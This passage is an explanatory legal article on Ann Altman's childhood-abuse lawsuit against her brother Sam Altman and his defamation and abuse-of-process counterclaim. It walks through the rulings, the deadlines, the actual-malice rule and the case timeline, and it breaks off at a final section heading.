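# Sam Altman's defamation counterclaim against his sister, and her answer to it

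## Who is suing whom, and over what?

Ann Altman is suing her older brother, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, in federal court in Missouri (*Altman v. Altman*). She alleges that he sexually abused her for about nine years of her childhood. He denies it and has countersued her for defamation (making a false statement of fact to others that harms someone's reputation) and abuse of process (using a court procedure for an improper purpose it was not designed to serve).

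On October 20, 2026, Judge Zachary Bluestone ended Altman's sister's side of the case in that court, dismissing her claims because she refused to appear for an independent medical examination, according to *US judge dismisses Sam Altman's sister's sexual abuse lawsuit*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. A federal court can order such an examination, by a clinician who is not treating the person, when that person's condition is in dispute. The judge had warned her that refusal would end the case.

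The abuse allegation has not gone to trial, and no judge or jury has found it true or false. The day after the ruling, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 stressed in *山姆·奥特曼再获法律胜利* (2026) that every dismissal so far had been on procedural grounds. Citing the Guardian, it added that Sam Altman's defamation claim was still proceeding.

### The siblings and the court

Sam Altman, who was 41 at the time of the October ruling, co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Ann Altman, whom the press often calls Annie, is the youngest of four siblings and was 30 when she sued. They have two brothers, Jack and Max. The family lived in Clayton, a suburb of St. Louis, but by January 2025 she was a citizen of Hawaii and he of California. She first made her accusations publicly in 2021, well before she sued, as Hetzner reported in *Sam Altman’s sister has taken her graphic claims he sexually abused her* (2025).

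The case is in the United States District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, under number 4:25-cv-00017. Neither sibling lived in Missouri by then, but Ann Altman could sue there because her allegations concern events there. The case is civil, so the main thing at stake for either of them is money, and no verdict could convict anyone of a crime.

Ann Altman sued her brother Sam, and he filed a counterclaim, which is a claim that the person sued brings against the plaintiff within the same case. News reports often call the counterclaim a "lawsuit", but Judge Bluestone is handling both sets of claims under one case number. In a single decision on March 20, 2026, the judge dismissed Ann Altman's two original claims as too late, with permission to try again, and let the counterclaim proceed. *Sam Altman's Defamation and Abuse of Process Case Against Sister*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy,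 a blog written mostly by law professors, reproduces long passages of the ruling.

Ann Altman was the plaintiff on her own claims and would have had to prove that the abuse she alleged happened. She is the defendant on the counterclaim, where her brother has to prove, among other things, that what she said about him was false. Both sets of claims therefore depend on much the same factual question, and the end of her claims did not settle it.

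Sam Altman filed his defamation counterclaim against his sister on Friday, March 7, 2025. Gulf News' *Sam Altman says sister defamed him with sex abuse claims* reports that he filed on a Friday, and another printing of the same story, Free Malaysia Today's *Sam Altman says sister defamed him with ‘false’ sex abuse claims* (2025), is dated March 8, 2025. Reporting on the March 2026 ruling for Reuters, Stempel wrote that Altman "may countersue" his sister, which a reader could take to mean that he had not yet done so.

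### The complaint of January 6, 2025

In her *Complaint* (2025), the document that opened her lawsuit, Ann Altman alleges that her brother Sam sexually abused her at the family home between approximately 1997 and 2006. She says the abuse began when she was three and he was twelve, and continued until she was eleven or twelve. Sam Altman denies all of it, calling the claims "deeply hurtful and entirely untrue" (quoted in Field, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman denies sexual abuse allegations made by his sister*).

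Sam Altman denied the accusations the day after she filed, in a joint statement with his mother and two brothers. The family attributed the accusations to mental health problems, a description Ann Altman has since disputed in court. They also wrote that they give her money every month and that she keeps demanding more, Hetzner reported. Sam Altman has since maintained that she began accusing him on social media only after the family refused her demands for money. Her lawyers say she is seeking justice and accountability, as any survivor of sexual abuse would, according to 凤凰网.

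Ann Altman alleges that the last acts took place when her brother was an adult and she was a minor. Based on the ages she gives, he would have turned 18 around 2003, partway through the period she describes. In April 2026 his lawyers argued that punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a plaintiff, cannot apply to anything he allegedly did as a minor, according to the news site Parameter.

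Ann Altman brought two counts, or legal claims, against her brother, one for sexual assault and one for sexual battery. Civil law treats these as different wrongs. Assault concerns fear, and she alleges that his conduct gave her a "well-founded fear of imminent peril". Battery concerns unlawful touching without consent. Both counts cover the same years and the same alleged conduct. Hetzner called battery the "lesser charge", which is misleading because neither count is a criminal charge and Ann Altman asked for the same sum on each. She alleges physical injury, psychological injury including post-traumatic stress disorder, medical bills and lost wages.

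Before setting out the counts, she also cited Missouri Revised Statutes section 537.046, the state's childhood sexual abuse statute, which gives people who allege childhood abuse more time to sue the alleged abuser. As she quoted it, a plaintiff has until ten years after turning 21, or three years after she discovered, or reasonably should have discovered, that the abuse caused her injury, whichever is later. She was 30, so she was within the first limit. But she cited the statute only as general background, and neither of her two counts was formally a claim under it. That choice became the central problem in March 2026.

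### Why the figure is $75,000

On each count, Ann Altman asked for more than $75,000 in actual damages, plus punitive damages and the costs of the suit. The $75,000 figure comes from a rule about which courts can hear which cases, so it is a poor guide to what a jury might have awarded.

Assault and battery claims arise under state law and normally go to state courts. A federal court can hear them if the two sides are citizens of different states and the amount in dispute is more than $75,000. Lawyers call this diversity jurisdiction, and it comes from 28 U.S.C. § 1332. Ann Altman cited that section, named Hawaii and California as the two states, and asked for more than $75,000.

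Press accounts differ on the total she demanded. Hetzner added the two counts together and reported $150,000, while 凤凰网 reported at least $75,000. She named no upper limit, and punitive damages would have come on top of either figure. Adding the counts is also doubtful, because courts do not generally let a plaintiff collect twice for one injury by pleading it as two counts.

Sam Altman is asking for far less, a symbolic one dollar, according to Ji (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman Accused of Sexual Assault by Sister*. A federal court that already has a case before it may generally also hear claims that grow out of the same dispute, so it can hear a counterclaim for one dollar even though a separate lawsuit for that amount could not have entered federal court on diversity grounds.

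### How the case moves: answers, motions and dismissals

A defendant who has been served with a complaint must respond or can lose by default. The summons attached to Ann Altman's complaint, a standard form, gives a defendant 21 days and allows two kinds of response. One is an answer, in which a party admits or denies each of the other side's allegations. Complaints are written in numbered paragraphs partly for this reason. For instance, Ann Altman alleges in her third paragraph that she and Sam Altman are biological siblings, which a defendant would simply admit. He would deny the paragraphs that allege abuse.

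Defendants usually put a counterclaim in the same document as their answer. The plaintiff must then respond as a defendant would, by answering the counterclaim or moving to dismiss it. This is why Ann Altman, who started the case, has also filed defences in it. Her first attempt to have the counterclaim dismissed failed in March 2026. In August 2026 she again asked the judge to throw out her brother's claims.

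The other possible response is a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a claim without a trial. The judge usually assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then allow the claim. He might find, for example, that the deadline for bringing it had passed. Both siblings had such motions before Judge Bluestone in March 2026. Sam Altman's motion against his sister's two counts succeeded, and her motion against his counterclaim failed.

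Neither ruling decided who is telling the truth. Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Sister’s Abuse Claims Against Him Dismissed for Now* (2026) quoted a statement to reporters by Ryan Mahoney, one of Ann Altman's lawyers, who said the ruling against her concerned "procedural matters" and had no bearing on the substance. Mahoney was speaking for a client who had just lost, but he was right about what the judge had decided. Judge Bluestone also did not find that Ann Altman had lied when he let the counterclaim go forward.

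A plaintiff may refile a claim dismissed without prejudice, but not one dismissed with prejudice. The March ruling was close to a dismissal without prejudice in practical effect. The two original counts had been filed too late and could not be revived, but Ann Altman could file an amended complaint, which replaces the first, and base it on the childhood sexual abuse statute. She did so, and the case continued under the same number.

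The October dismissal was with prejudice, so Ann Altman cannot bring the same suit in that court again. 凤凰网 reported this in *美法官驳回安妮·奥特曼性虐待诉讼 永久性禁止重诉* (2026), relaying an article in The Verge. Reuters left it out of its own report, so the evidence is second-hand, though nothing in the other coverage contradicts it. The judge refused Sam Altman's request that his sister pay his legal fees and costs.

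凤凰网's longer article describes one lawsuit, with an original and an amended complaint, each of which was dismissed, but its heading said Ann Altman had sued three times in two years.

### Timeline

- **January 6, 2025:** Ann Altman files her complaint in the Eastern District of Missouri.
- **January 7, 2025:** Sam Altman, his mother and his two brothers publish a joint statement denying the allegations.
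- **March 7, 2025:** Sam Altman files his counterclaim.
- **March 20, 2026:** Judge Bluestone dismisses her two counts, allows her to amend her complaint, and lets the counterclaim proceed.
- **Between March 20 and April 15, 2026:** Ann Altman files an amended complaint under the childhood sexual abuse statute.
- **April 15, 2026:** Sam Altman asks the judge to dismiss the amended complaint and argues that the statute does not permit punitive damages.
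- **August 2026:** Ann Altman asks the judge to throw out the counterclaim and disputes her brother's statement that she is mentally ill.
- **October 2026:** Santos Perez, one of her lawyers, withdraws from the case; Laura Politi still represents her.
- **October 20, 2026:** Judge Bluestone dismisses her claims over the refused medical examination and denies Sam Altman's request for fees and costs.

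## What does Sam Altman accuse his sister of, and what must he prove?

Sam Altman alleges that his sister, Ann Altman, made up her accusations of abuse. He says she began accusing him after the family refused her demands for unrestricted financial support, repeated the accusations online for years, and then sued him to increase the pressure. She maintains that her accusations are true. Because he is a public figure, he would have to prove both that her statements were false and that she knew they were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

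Altman filed the counterclaim in March 2025, and Judge Bluestone ruled on it in March 2026. Some reports nevertheless give the impression that Altman filed it in April 2026, when his sister's amended complaint put the case back in the news. Complex's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Faces Renewed Sexual Abuse Lawsuit Filed by Sister*, about the amended complaint of April 1, describes his countersuit in the present tense in a subheading. Aaj TV's *Sam Altman seeks to block punitive damages in sister’s abuse lawsuit* (2026) likewise reported on April 16 that he "is countersuing".

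### The dispute over money

Sam Altman says that he and his family supported his sister for years through their late father's estate, and offered to help with medical expenses, housing and employment. He says they were careful about how they gave this support because of what he describes as her mental health issues and harmful behaviour, a description she disputes. He says they refused her demands for "financial autonomy", as Judge Bluestone put it in summarising the counterclaim. He alleges that she retaliated with a smear campaign against her brothers, according to the passages of the March ruling published in The Volokh Conspiracy.

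Sam Altman's lawyers said his sister had demanded "unrestricted financial support", and Ynetnews quoted him as saying she wanted "greater and greater" amounts. Gulf News reported that Ryan Mahoney, one of Ann Altman's lawyers, called the counterclaim predictable and unfortunate and said the true account was in her own filings.

Even if Sam Altman proved all of this account of the money, he would not have proved that the accusations are false. Someone who was abused as a child may also ask relatives for money and be angry when they refuse. The money dispute is more relevant to whether his sister knew her accusations were false and whether she sued for an improper purpose, both of which he must also prove. She was accusing him publicly by 2021, so his explanation is strongest on both points if he can show that the family had refused her money before then.

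### The statements he sues over

Sam Altman alleges "a continuous stream" of false accusations on several platforms. Judge Bluestone gave these examples in the March ruling:

- **From 2021, on Twitter (now X):** Ann Altman wrote that she had experienced several kinds of abuse from her siblings, "mostly Sam Altman and some from Jack Altman".
- **March 2023:** She posted about the alleged conduct of a 13-year-old brother when she was four.
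- **Undated:** She wrote that she had experienced "every single form of abuse with him".
- **Through 2024:** She made further accusations, including in a work of poetry.
- **Undated, on TikTok:** She posted videos accusing "older siblings" and "an almost tech billionaire".

The 2021 post also accuses Jack Altman, but he has no claim in this case, and Sam Altman can sue only over what his sister said about him.

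### The elements of defamation

In Missouri, a defamation plaintiff must prove that the defendant (1) published (2) a defamatory statement that (3) identified the plaintiff, (4) was false, (5) was published with the required degree of fault and (6) damaged the plaintiff's reputation. The Missouri Supreme Court listed these six elements in *Apperson v. Kaminsky* in January 2026.

Judge Bluestone held that California law applies to the defamation claim, even though the court is in St. Louis, Missouri. Sam Altman lives in California, and courts often apply the law of the state where the person suing lives, because a damaged reputation usually hurts most there. Most of the elements are much the same in both states, but the rules on harm and the deadline differ, and both differences could affect the outcome.

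Publication is easy to prove here, because in defamation law it only means communicating the statement to someone other than the person it is about. A tweet that one stranger reads is enough. There is also little doubt that an accusation of child sexual abuse is defamatory, meaning that it would lower a person in the eyes of others.

Identification is simple for the posts that name Sam Altman and harder for the others. A statement can refer to him without naming him, but he must then show that people could take it to be about him and that at least one person did. "Older siblings" could mean any of Ann Altman's three brothers. "An almost tech billionaire" is more specific, and a viewer who had seen her earlier posts would probably know whom she meant. The March 2023 post gives ages nine years apart, the same gap as in her complaint against Sam Altman. At trial he could call a witness who read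 or watched these posts and understood them to be about him.

### Who has to prove what is true?

On the counterclaim, Sam Altman has the burden of proving that the abuse his sister Ann alleges did not happen. American law requires public figures who sue for defamation to prove that the statement was false, and Missouri requires this of every plaintiff. Under the old common law, courts presumed that a damaging statement was false, and the speaker had to prove it true, as is still the case in England.

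It is hard to prove that alleged abuse in a family home between 1997 and 2006 did not happen. Sam Altman can testify that nothing happened, and relatives can describe the household, but few people can account for every hour of a childhood. Ann Altman can testify too. If the jurors found both siblings equally believable and could not decide, he would lose on defamation. The same undecided jury would have had to rule against her on her own claims. A verdict against him on defamation would therefore not mean the jury had found that he abused her.

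He must also show that her statements were not substantially true. An accusation that gets a year or an age wrong is still substantially true if its main point is true. If a jury believed that some abuse took place but rejected parts of her account, Sam Altman would struggle to win on the general accusation, although he might still argue that a particular, more serious statement was false.

Calling an accusation an opinion does not protect it if it can be proved false. "My brother was cruel to me" might pass as opinion, since people disagree about what counts as cruel, but whether he sexually abused her is a question of fact. Under California law, a defamatory statement is still unlawful when it appears in a creative work, including the poetry.

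### Actual malice

Private individuals who sue for defamation usually need to show only that the speaker was careless about the truth. Public figures have to show actual malice, which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, the rule has little to do with spite. Even a sister who hated her brother would not have acted with actual malice if she told the truth or was honestly mistaken.

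The US Supreme Court created the rule for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and soon extended it to public figures. Its main reason was that people who fear being sued over honest errors will withhold even true statements about powerful people. The Court later added that public figures can usually reach an audience to answer an accusation, and have generally accepted more scrutiny than other people. Sam Altman's joint statement of January 2025, for example, was carried by news outlets around the world and reached an audience that a private person could not.

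The standard of proof is also higher. Most civil claims succeed if they are more likely true than not, but a public figure must show actual malice by "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a stricter standard than the usual civil one but less strict than the criminal one.

In a typical defamation case against a newspaper, falsity and actual malice are separate questions, because a reporter relies on other people and may have had good reason to believe them. Ann Altman, by contrast, is describing what she says happened to her. Even if it did not happen, she does not necessarily know that, because a person can sincerely believe a memory that is wrong, particularly one from early childhood. A jury that thought her sincere but mistaken would have to find for her.

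In January 2025 Sam Altman's family attributed his sister's accusations to mental health problems, which makes his counterclaim harder to prove. To establish actual malice, he must show that she knew the accusations were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Mental health problems don't rule that out, but the more a jury accepts that she believes what she says, the weaker his proof would be. His best answer is the money dispute, since it gives her a reason to make something up. Her lawyers could reply that a motive to lie is weak evidence that someone lied, especially when he must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

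### Harm to reputation

Sam Altman's lawyers said his sister's statements had tarnished his reputation and caused him emotional pain, Free Malaysia Today reported. Under Missouri law, only the harm to his reputation would satisfy the last element of defamation. In *Apperson*, the Missouri Supreme Court described an earlier case in which a woman sued Wal-Mart over a poster. She said it had left her embarrassed, shocked and mad, but she could not name anyone who thought less of her after seeing it, and she lost.

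*Apperson* resembles the Altman case in some ways. Mouna Apperson sued two former partners who had accused Apperson of sexual violence, one of them in a long social media campaign. Apperson testified to losing a speaking engagement and shared office space, and to having to leave home for seven months after a group of people, several of them armed, came to the house. The trial judge ended the case because the only evidence of harm was Apperson's own testimony. The state supreme court disagreed and ordered a new trial of all the claims against one former partner and the one remaining claim against the other. It held that a plaintiff's own testimony can be enough if it describes real damage to reputation and not just hurt feelings.

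If Missouri law applied, Sam Altman could testify about the harm himself, but he would have to point to something specific, such as a business partner who pulled out or an acquaintance who began to avoid him. That might be difficult, because his company grew enormously in the years when his sister was posting. Missouri is stricter than many other states because it does not presume any harm, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *#TheyLied Defamation Plaintiff, Suing Over Rape Allegations, Can Prove Reputational Harm* (2026) pointed out. California generally presumes harm when a statement accuses someone of a serious crime, though a public figure must first prove actual malice. Judge Bluestone's choice of California law therefore probably relieves Sam Altman of one of the harder parts of a Missouri defamation case.

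### Deadlines, and why the posts matter more than the complaint

Missouri gives people two years to sue for defamation. Counting back from March 7, 2025, that limit would cover statements made since March 7, 2023. The 2021 tweet would be too old, and the 2024 statements would be in time. The March 2023 post would be in time only if she wrote it on or after March 7.

California allows one year, which would leave only the statements made since March 7, 2024. It isn't clear which limit applies. A court can apply another state's law to the substance of a claim and still use its own deadline. But Missouri has a "borrowing" statute, which bars claims that are already too late in the state where they arose. Judges do not always accept the shorter limit. In the defamation case *Olivet University v. Rouhandeh*, as summarised by Midpage, the defendant argued for California's one-year limit, but the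 court applied Florida law and its two-year limit.

The time limit for suing usually starts when a statement is first published, and it does not restart each day an old post stays online. A new post repeating the accusation is a new statement with its own deadline. The person being sued normally has to raise lateness as a defence, or she can lose it. Even if some older posts are too late to sue over, Sam Altman could still try to use them as evidence of how the accusations began and changed.

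His sister's complaint of January 2025 was well within either limit and contains the most detailed version of her accusations, but Sam Altman cannot base a defamation claim on it. An absolute privilege protects statements in court papers that relate to the case, even deliberate lies. Without it, almost any plaintiff who accused someone of wrongdoing could face a defamation claim in return, and witnesses would have reason to stay away. Courts rely on other penalties for lying, such as prosecution for perjury when the lie is under oath.

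That privilege does not cover a TikTok video or a tweet, even one that makes the same accusation as the complaint. The defamation claim is therefore based on Ann Altman's public posts, some of which she made years before she sued. Her brother needed a different kind of claim to hold her liable for the lawsuit itself.

### Abuse of process

Sam Altman's other claim is that his sister misused the court by suing him. Judge Bluestone applied Missouri law to this claim, so Sam Altman must prove that his sister used a court procedure improperly, that she did so for an improper purpose, and that this caused damage.

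To prove abuse of process, Sam Altman must show that his sister, Ann Altman, used her lawsuit to get something a lawsuit is not meant to deliver. A bad motive, such as spite, is not enough if she sought only what the court could award. He alleges that she really wanted the family to support her without conditions, and that she also meant to embarrass him and punish him for refusing. A jury could have ordered him to pay damages if she proved the abuse she alleged, but it could not have ordered the family to provide that support.

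In practice the distinction is hard to draw. Most people who sue hope the other side will settle, and a settlement can include things that no judge would order. If wanting money from a relative were enough, many ordinary family lawsuits would qualify. The strongest evidence for Sam Altman would be something like a message in which his sister offered to drop the case, or never to bring it, in return for regular payments. Evidence only that she wanted money would be much weaker, because anyone who sues for damages wants money.

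TMZ's *Sam Altman Rips His Sister, Claims She's Thirsty for Attention* (2026) reports that he has since suggested another motive, accusing her in October 2026 of using the lawsuit to gain social media followers. Wanting attention may make her look less sincere to a jury, but on its own it seems closer to the kind of bad motive that the law disregards.

Sam Altman might win on abuse of process without proving that the abuse his sister alleges never took place. Falsity is not one of the claim's three elements, and a person could in principle misuse a lawsuit over something that happened. But he alleges that her suit was baseless, and it is hard to imagine a jury believing her accusations and still holding her liable for suing over them.

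### Why he did not sue for malicious prosecution

The more obvious claim against someone who brings a baseless lawsuit is malicious prosecution, which despite its name also covers civil cases. Sam Altman could not bring that claim when he filed his counterclaim, for the reason given in the Missouri Supreme Court's *State ex rel. O’Basuyi v. Vincent* (2014).

Patrick O'Basuyi had sued a property company called TriStar and other defendants, alleging breach of an oral contract and making related claims. The defendants counterclaimed for malicious prosecution, alleging that the suit had no merit and that O'Basuyi had brought it to harass them. The trial judge decided to put both sides' claims before the same jury. O'Basuyi asked the state supreme court to stop this, and it did.

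The court began with the elements of malicious prosecution. The claimant must prove that the other party started an earlier suit against him, that the suit ended in his favour, that there was no probable cause for it, that the other party acted with malice, and that he suffered damage. While the first suit is still running, it has not ended in his favour, so the claim does not yet exist. Defendants had relied on a 2006 decision, *Standridge*, to file such counterclaims early and have them decided later. The court said that *Standridge* should no longer be read that way. A federal judge in Missouri also rejected that reading in *Robinett v. Tarr*, where another defendant had relied on *Standridge*.

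The judges in *O'Basuyi* also worried that people with valid claims might be afraid to sue if defendants could respond with a malicious prosecution claim in the same case. The jury would then hear evidence about the plaintiff's motives that had nothing to do with whether the original claim was true.

An abuse of process claim doesn't require the earlier case to be over, so Sam Altman could bring one immediately. But his version looks a lot like malicious prosecution, since he alleges that his sister filed a baseless suit for a bad reason. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote about the March ruling on The Volokh Conspiracy, thought the result might have been different in states where merely filing a lawsuit can never be an abuse of process. Missouri's rules are somewhat inconsistent, because the state makes defendants wait to sue for malicious prosecution, partly to avoid deterring plaintiffs,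 but lets them bring a similar claim for abuse of process immediately.

### Why one dollar?

Sam Altman said he requested $1 because he did not want to hurt his sister financially, Ynetnews reported. He says he wants a jury to find that what she said about him is untrue. A token award like this, called nominal damages, records that one person violated another's rights, without trying to compensate for a loss.

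The defamation claim suits that aim better than the abuse of process claim does. Falsity is an element of defamation, so a jury could not find for him on that claim without deciding that at least one of her statements about him was false. A loss would tell the public much less. The jurors might have believed her, or they might have doubted her but thought she was sincere. Unless the judge asked them to answer separate questions, the public would not know which.

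Altman must meet the same standard of proof even though he is asking for only a dollar. The request fits California's rule on harm, which lets a jury presume some damage and award a token amount without hearing about lost business. Under Missouri's rule, he would have had to prove real damage to his reputation to collect even that dollar.

The small sum Altman seeks limits what his sister would owe if she lost, but the case could still be expensive for her. In American courts each side normally pays its own lawyers, and defending a claim for $1 can take as much work as defending one for $1 million. Six lawyers from two firms were representing Altman at the time of the March ruling.

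### Do such suits discourage people from alleging abuse?

The main argument against defamation suits over abuse allegations is that the risk of being sued will keep some people from speaking up. Someone who accuses a rich or famous person may face years of legal bills and questioning about her private life, even if she is telling the truth. In *O'Basuyi*, the Missouri Supreme Court feared that counterclaims for malicious prosecution would deter valid claims, and that concern applies here too. It still applies even though Ann Altman sued first, because part of the counterclaim seeks to hold her liable for suing.

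Since 2024, section 47.1 of California's Civil Code has protected people who speak publicly about sexual assault, harassment or discrimination, if they speak without malice and had a reasonable basis for a complaint. A speaker who defeats a defamation suit on this ground can recover her legal fees and triple the damages that the suit caused her. It is unclear whether the section would cover Ann Altman's posts. If it did, the main question would probably again be malice, which depends on what she believed when she wrote them.

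The reply is that a person who has been falsely accused has few other ways to get a court to rule on the accusation. His denial proves little, because a guilty person might also deny it. If prosecutors never charge him, he cannot be acquitted. If his accuser never sues, or her suit is dismissed on procedural grounds, no court decides whether she was right. Ann Altman's claims were dismissed on procedural grounds, which left the counterclaim as the only part of the case in which a jury might still decide whether her accusations are true.

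Both arguments are strong, and the actual malice rule is the law's main compromise between them. It protects a person who sincerely believes her own accusation from paying damages, even if she is wrong. But she gets that protection only after she has paid to defend herself. And an innocent man whose accuser is sincere would lose his suit, and many people would take the verdict as proof that he did it.

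## Why did the judge dismiss her first complaint but let his counterclaim proceed?

Judge Zachary Bluestone dismissed Ann Altman's two counts on March 20, 2026, because the deadline for suing over assault and battery had passed years before she filed. She had cited a Missouri statute with a longer deadline, but she had not sued under it. Bluestone let Sam Altman's counterclaim proceed because her main objection was that her accusations were true, and a judge cannot decide that without hearing evidence.

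Ann Altman's complaint gave her age and the years of the alleged abuse, so her brother could argue that she had sued too late even if everything in it was true. The judge wrote that both sides at least agreed the claims were disturbing, "particularly so if they prove true but nonetheless unfortunate if not" (quoted in Business Insider, *Judge throws out Sam Altman's sister's lawsuit accusing him of sexual abuse*).

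### The statute she cited but did not sue under

In Missouri, a person who alleges childhood sexual abuse can bring an ordinary tort claim, which is a civil claim for a wrong such as battery, under judge-made law. They can also sue under the childhood sexual abuse statute, section 537.046, for injury or illness that the abuse caused. Ann Altman's complaint mixed the two by quoting the statute and then bringing two tort counts.

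When her brother moved to dismiss those counts, she replied that the statute set a special deadline for them. The judge disagreed, but he called her confusion "understandable" in passages published by The Volokh Conspiracy, because the statute seems to have worked that way at first. Counsel Stack's *Childhood sexual abuse, injury or illness defined* (2026) shows that the legislature passed it in 1990 and rewrote it in 2004. The 1990 version extended the deadline for "any civil action" over childhood sexual abuse, which could include a battery claim, but the 2004 version extended it only for "an action brought pursuant to this section".

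The Missouri Supreme Court settled the meaning of the new words in a case against the Boy Scouts, which Midpage's *State ex rel. Heart of America Council, Boy Scouts of America* (2016) summarises. A man using the name John Doe alleged that a scoutmaster had abused him between 1992 and 1997. He sued in April 2011, shortly before his 31st birthday, with a claim under the statute and separate claims for battery and negligence. The court held that the statute's deadline did not cover battery or negligence, so those claims were too late. His claim under the statute also failed against the Boy Scouts, because the statute allows suits only against the person who allegedly committed the abuse. That limit did not block Ann Altman's claim, because she was suing the person she accused.

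Sam Altman's lawyers had good reason to know the case. Judge Laura Denvir Stith's 2016 opinion lists two lawyers from HeplerBroom for the Boy Scouts, and that firm was one of the two representing Altman at the time of the March ruling.

Judge Bluestone gave Ann Altman until April 3 to amend her complaint, though he could have ended her suit at that point. She had formally brought only tort counts, but he observed that her complaint "may well state" a claim under the statute. She had asked for permission to amend if the tort counts were too late, and Sam Altman did not oppose that. The judge credited him with appearing to accept that "all is not lost" for her.

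Press accounts differed sharply on who had won. Business Insider reported in its headline that the judge had thrown out her lawsuit, while Singh (2026), in *Sam Altman's Sibling Is Taking Him to Trial*, wrote that the case had "survived its first major legal test". Both were partly right, since the judge dismissed every count she had brought but left her a way to continue. However, no judge had ordered a trial, despite Singh's headline.

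### When did the assault and battery counts expire?

Judge Bluestone said the dismissed claims expired in 2008, according to Mediaweek's *OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman accused of sexual abuse by sister*. The Volokh Conspiracy's excerpts do not include his reasoning for that date, and some Missouri cases support a later date.

Missouri gives people two years to sue for assault or battery, but that period does not run while they are under 21. CHILD USA, which campaigns for longer deadlines, reproduces the section containing this exception in its guide *Missouri Child Sex Abuse SOLs*. Prewitt (2002), in *April Ridder and Ernest Ridder, Appellants v. Rudolph Hibsch, Respondent*, applied both rules for the Missouri Court of Appeals. April Ridder had sued an uncle over alleged childhood abuse, and the court calculated that her battery claim would ordinarily have expired when she turned 23. Ann Altman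 turned 23 in January 2017. Whether her deadline fell in 2008 or 2017 did not affect the result, because she sued in 2025.

Missouri has a separate ten-year deadline for suits against close relatives over sexual contact. Ridder relied on it when she sued three days before turning 28, which would have been in time if the ten years ran from her 18th birthday. The court followed an earlier state supreme court decision and held that the period ran from the alleged acts, so she was too late. The judges pointed out that someone abused at six or seven could lose the right to sue before being old enough to use it, and wrote that they would have decided differently without the precedent. Neither way of counting would have helped Ann Altman, because ten years from the last alleged acts ended around 2016 and ten years from her 18th birthday ended in January 2022.

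Her tort counts would also have been too late under the 1990 version of the childhood sexual abuse statute. Prewitt described that version as allowing a plaintiff to sue within five years of turning 18 or three years of discovering the injury. It covered more kinds of claim than the present statute but gave less time. Ann Altman needed the coverage of the 1990 version and the deadline of the 2004 version, and Missouri has never had a statute with both.

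### How close was she to the statute's deadline?

If Ann Altman had sued under the statute from the start, she would have met the deadline. The limit of ten years after turning 21 ran out on her 31st birthday, which according to Singh was two days after she filed on January 6, 2025. Singh openly believes her allegations, but that does not affect the date of her birthday.

The statute's alternative deadline, three years from discovery, can expire much later. Under the wording in FindLaw's *Childhood sexual abuse, injury or illness defined* (2025), the three years run from when the plaintiff discovers the link between the abuse and the harm. A woman who had always remembered being abused might learn only at 40, perhaps from a doctor, that it had made her ill. She could then sue until she was 43, unless a court decided that she should have made the connection sooner.

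Ann Altman might have struggled to rely on this alternative. She was publicly accusing her brother by 2021. If she already believed then that the alleged abuse had injured her, the three-year period would have ended in 2024, before she sued. Her lawyers could have answered that knowing about abuse is different from knowing that it caused post-traumatic stress disorder, one of the injuries she alleges.

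Missouri courts have been unsympathetic to that kind of answer in ordinary tort cases. In *Dempsey v. Johnston* (2009), which CHILD USA cites, the court refused to extend the time to sue for a man who had "always remembered what had happened to him" and knew it was wrong, although he had not known about his injuries. The statute's wording is more generous than that rule, but the age limit was still much safer for Ann Altman because she only had to prove her date of birth to meet it.

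### Why the amended complaint had to count as filed in 2025

Ann Altman filed her amended complaint on April 1, 2026, when she was 32 and almost fifteen months past the age limit. A new lawsuit would probably have been too late, although Business Insider wrote that the judge had given her time "to file a new lawsuit". She had to amend the old one and have the court treat the new claim as if she had brought it in January 2025, which lawyers call relation back.

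Rule 15 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a new claim relate back to the original complaint when it arises from the same conduct the plaintiff described, or tried to describe, there. Deadlines exist partly to spare people from defending against old accusations without warning, and a defendant already being sued over the same events has had that warning.

Her amendment seems to fit the rule well, because she was still suing the same person over the same alleged abuse and had quoted the statute in the original complaint. Her brother could have pointed out that a claim under the statute is legally separate from a battery claim, as the state supreme court had held in the Boy Scouts case. But the federal rule depends on the underlying events, so a plaintiff can usually change the legal basis of her claim without losing the original filing date.

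### Did the 2025 change to the statute matter?

While the case was under way, Missouri amended the statute to update the list of offences that count as childhood sexual abuse and to make nondisclosure agreements in such cases unenforceable. The changes took effect on August 28, 2025. A separate bill to lengthen the deadline failed, according to CHILD USA's *2026 SOL Tracker* (2026), so the age limit is still 31.

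The legislature also changed which cases the statute covers. The earlier version applied to any action "commenced" on or after August 28, 2004, even if the claim had already expired under older rules. A 2025 Missouri House draft replaces that language with any action "arising" on or after August 28, 2025. CHILD USA describes the amendment as covering some claims that had already expired, which is hard to reconcile with the deletion. The state supreme court also held in 1993 that Missouri's constitution bars the legislature from reviving expired claims.

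The new wording could cause difficulty for someone who sues now for the first time over alleged abuse from decades ago, because it is unclear when such an action "arises". Ann Altman probably avoided this problem. If her amended claim counted as filed in January 2025, the earlier wording applied and she was in time. If it did not, the new wording could not help her, because the deadline is the same in both versions.

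*Senate Bill No. 1140*, which a Missouri state senator proposed in 2026, would remove the deadline. But it keeps the same "arising" wording and the same date, so it would be unlikely to help people with older allegations.

### Why the defamation claim went forward

When the judge considered Ann Altman's motion to dismiss the counterclaim, he had to assume that Sam Altman's version of events was true, so her strongest argument, that she had told the truth, could not succeed yet. The judge accepted that a jury might believe her, but it might also find that she had made false accusations to injure her brother's reputation. He wrote that "it is not for the Court to make that finding at this juncture".

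Judge Bluestone spent less time on her other objections. She argued that her statements were only opinions, which he found "even less compelling", since a jury could find them true or false. She also argued that her poetry was "entirely protected". In response, he cited a 2022 California case in which Nona Gaprindashvili, a chess champion, had sued Netflix over a line about her in the fictional series *The Queen's Gambit*. The court in that case held that a work of fiction can be defamatory. Judge Bluestone reasoned that otherwise people could escape liability by presenting their accusations as art.

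Ann Altman also said that her brother had failed to allege actual malice. The judge replied that Sam Altman had alleged it throughout the counterclaim, and that whether he could prove it was "another matter". At that stage, in March 2026, he needed only to make the allegation plausible, which is far easier than proving it at trial.

### Why the abuse of process claim went forward

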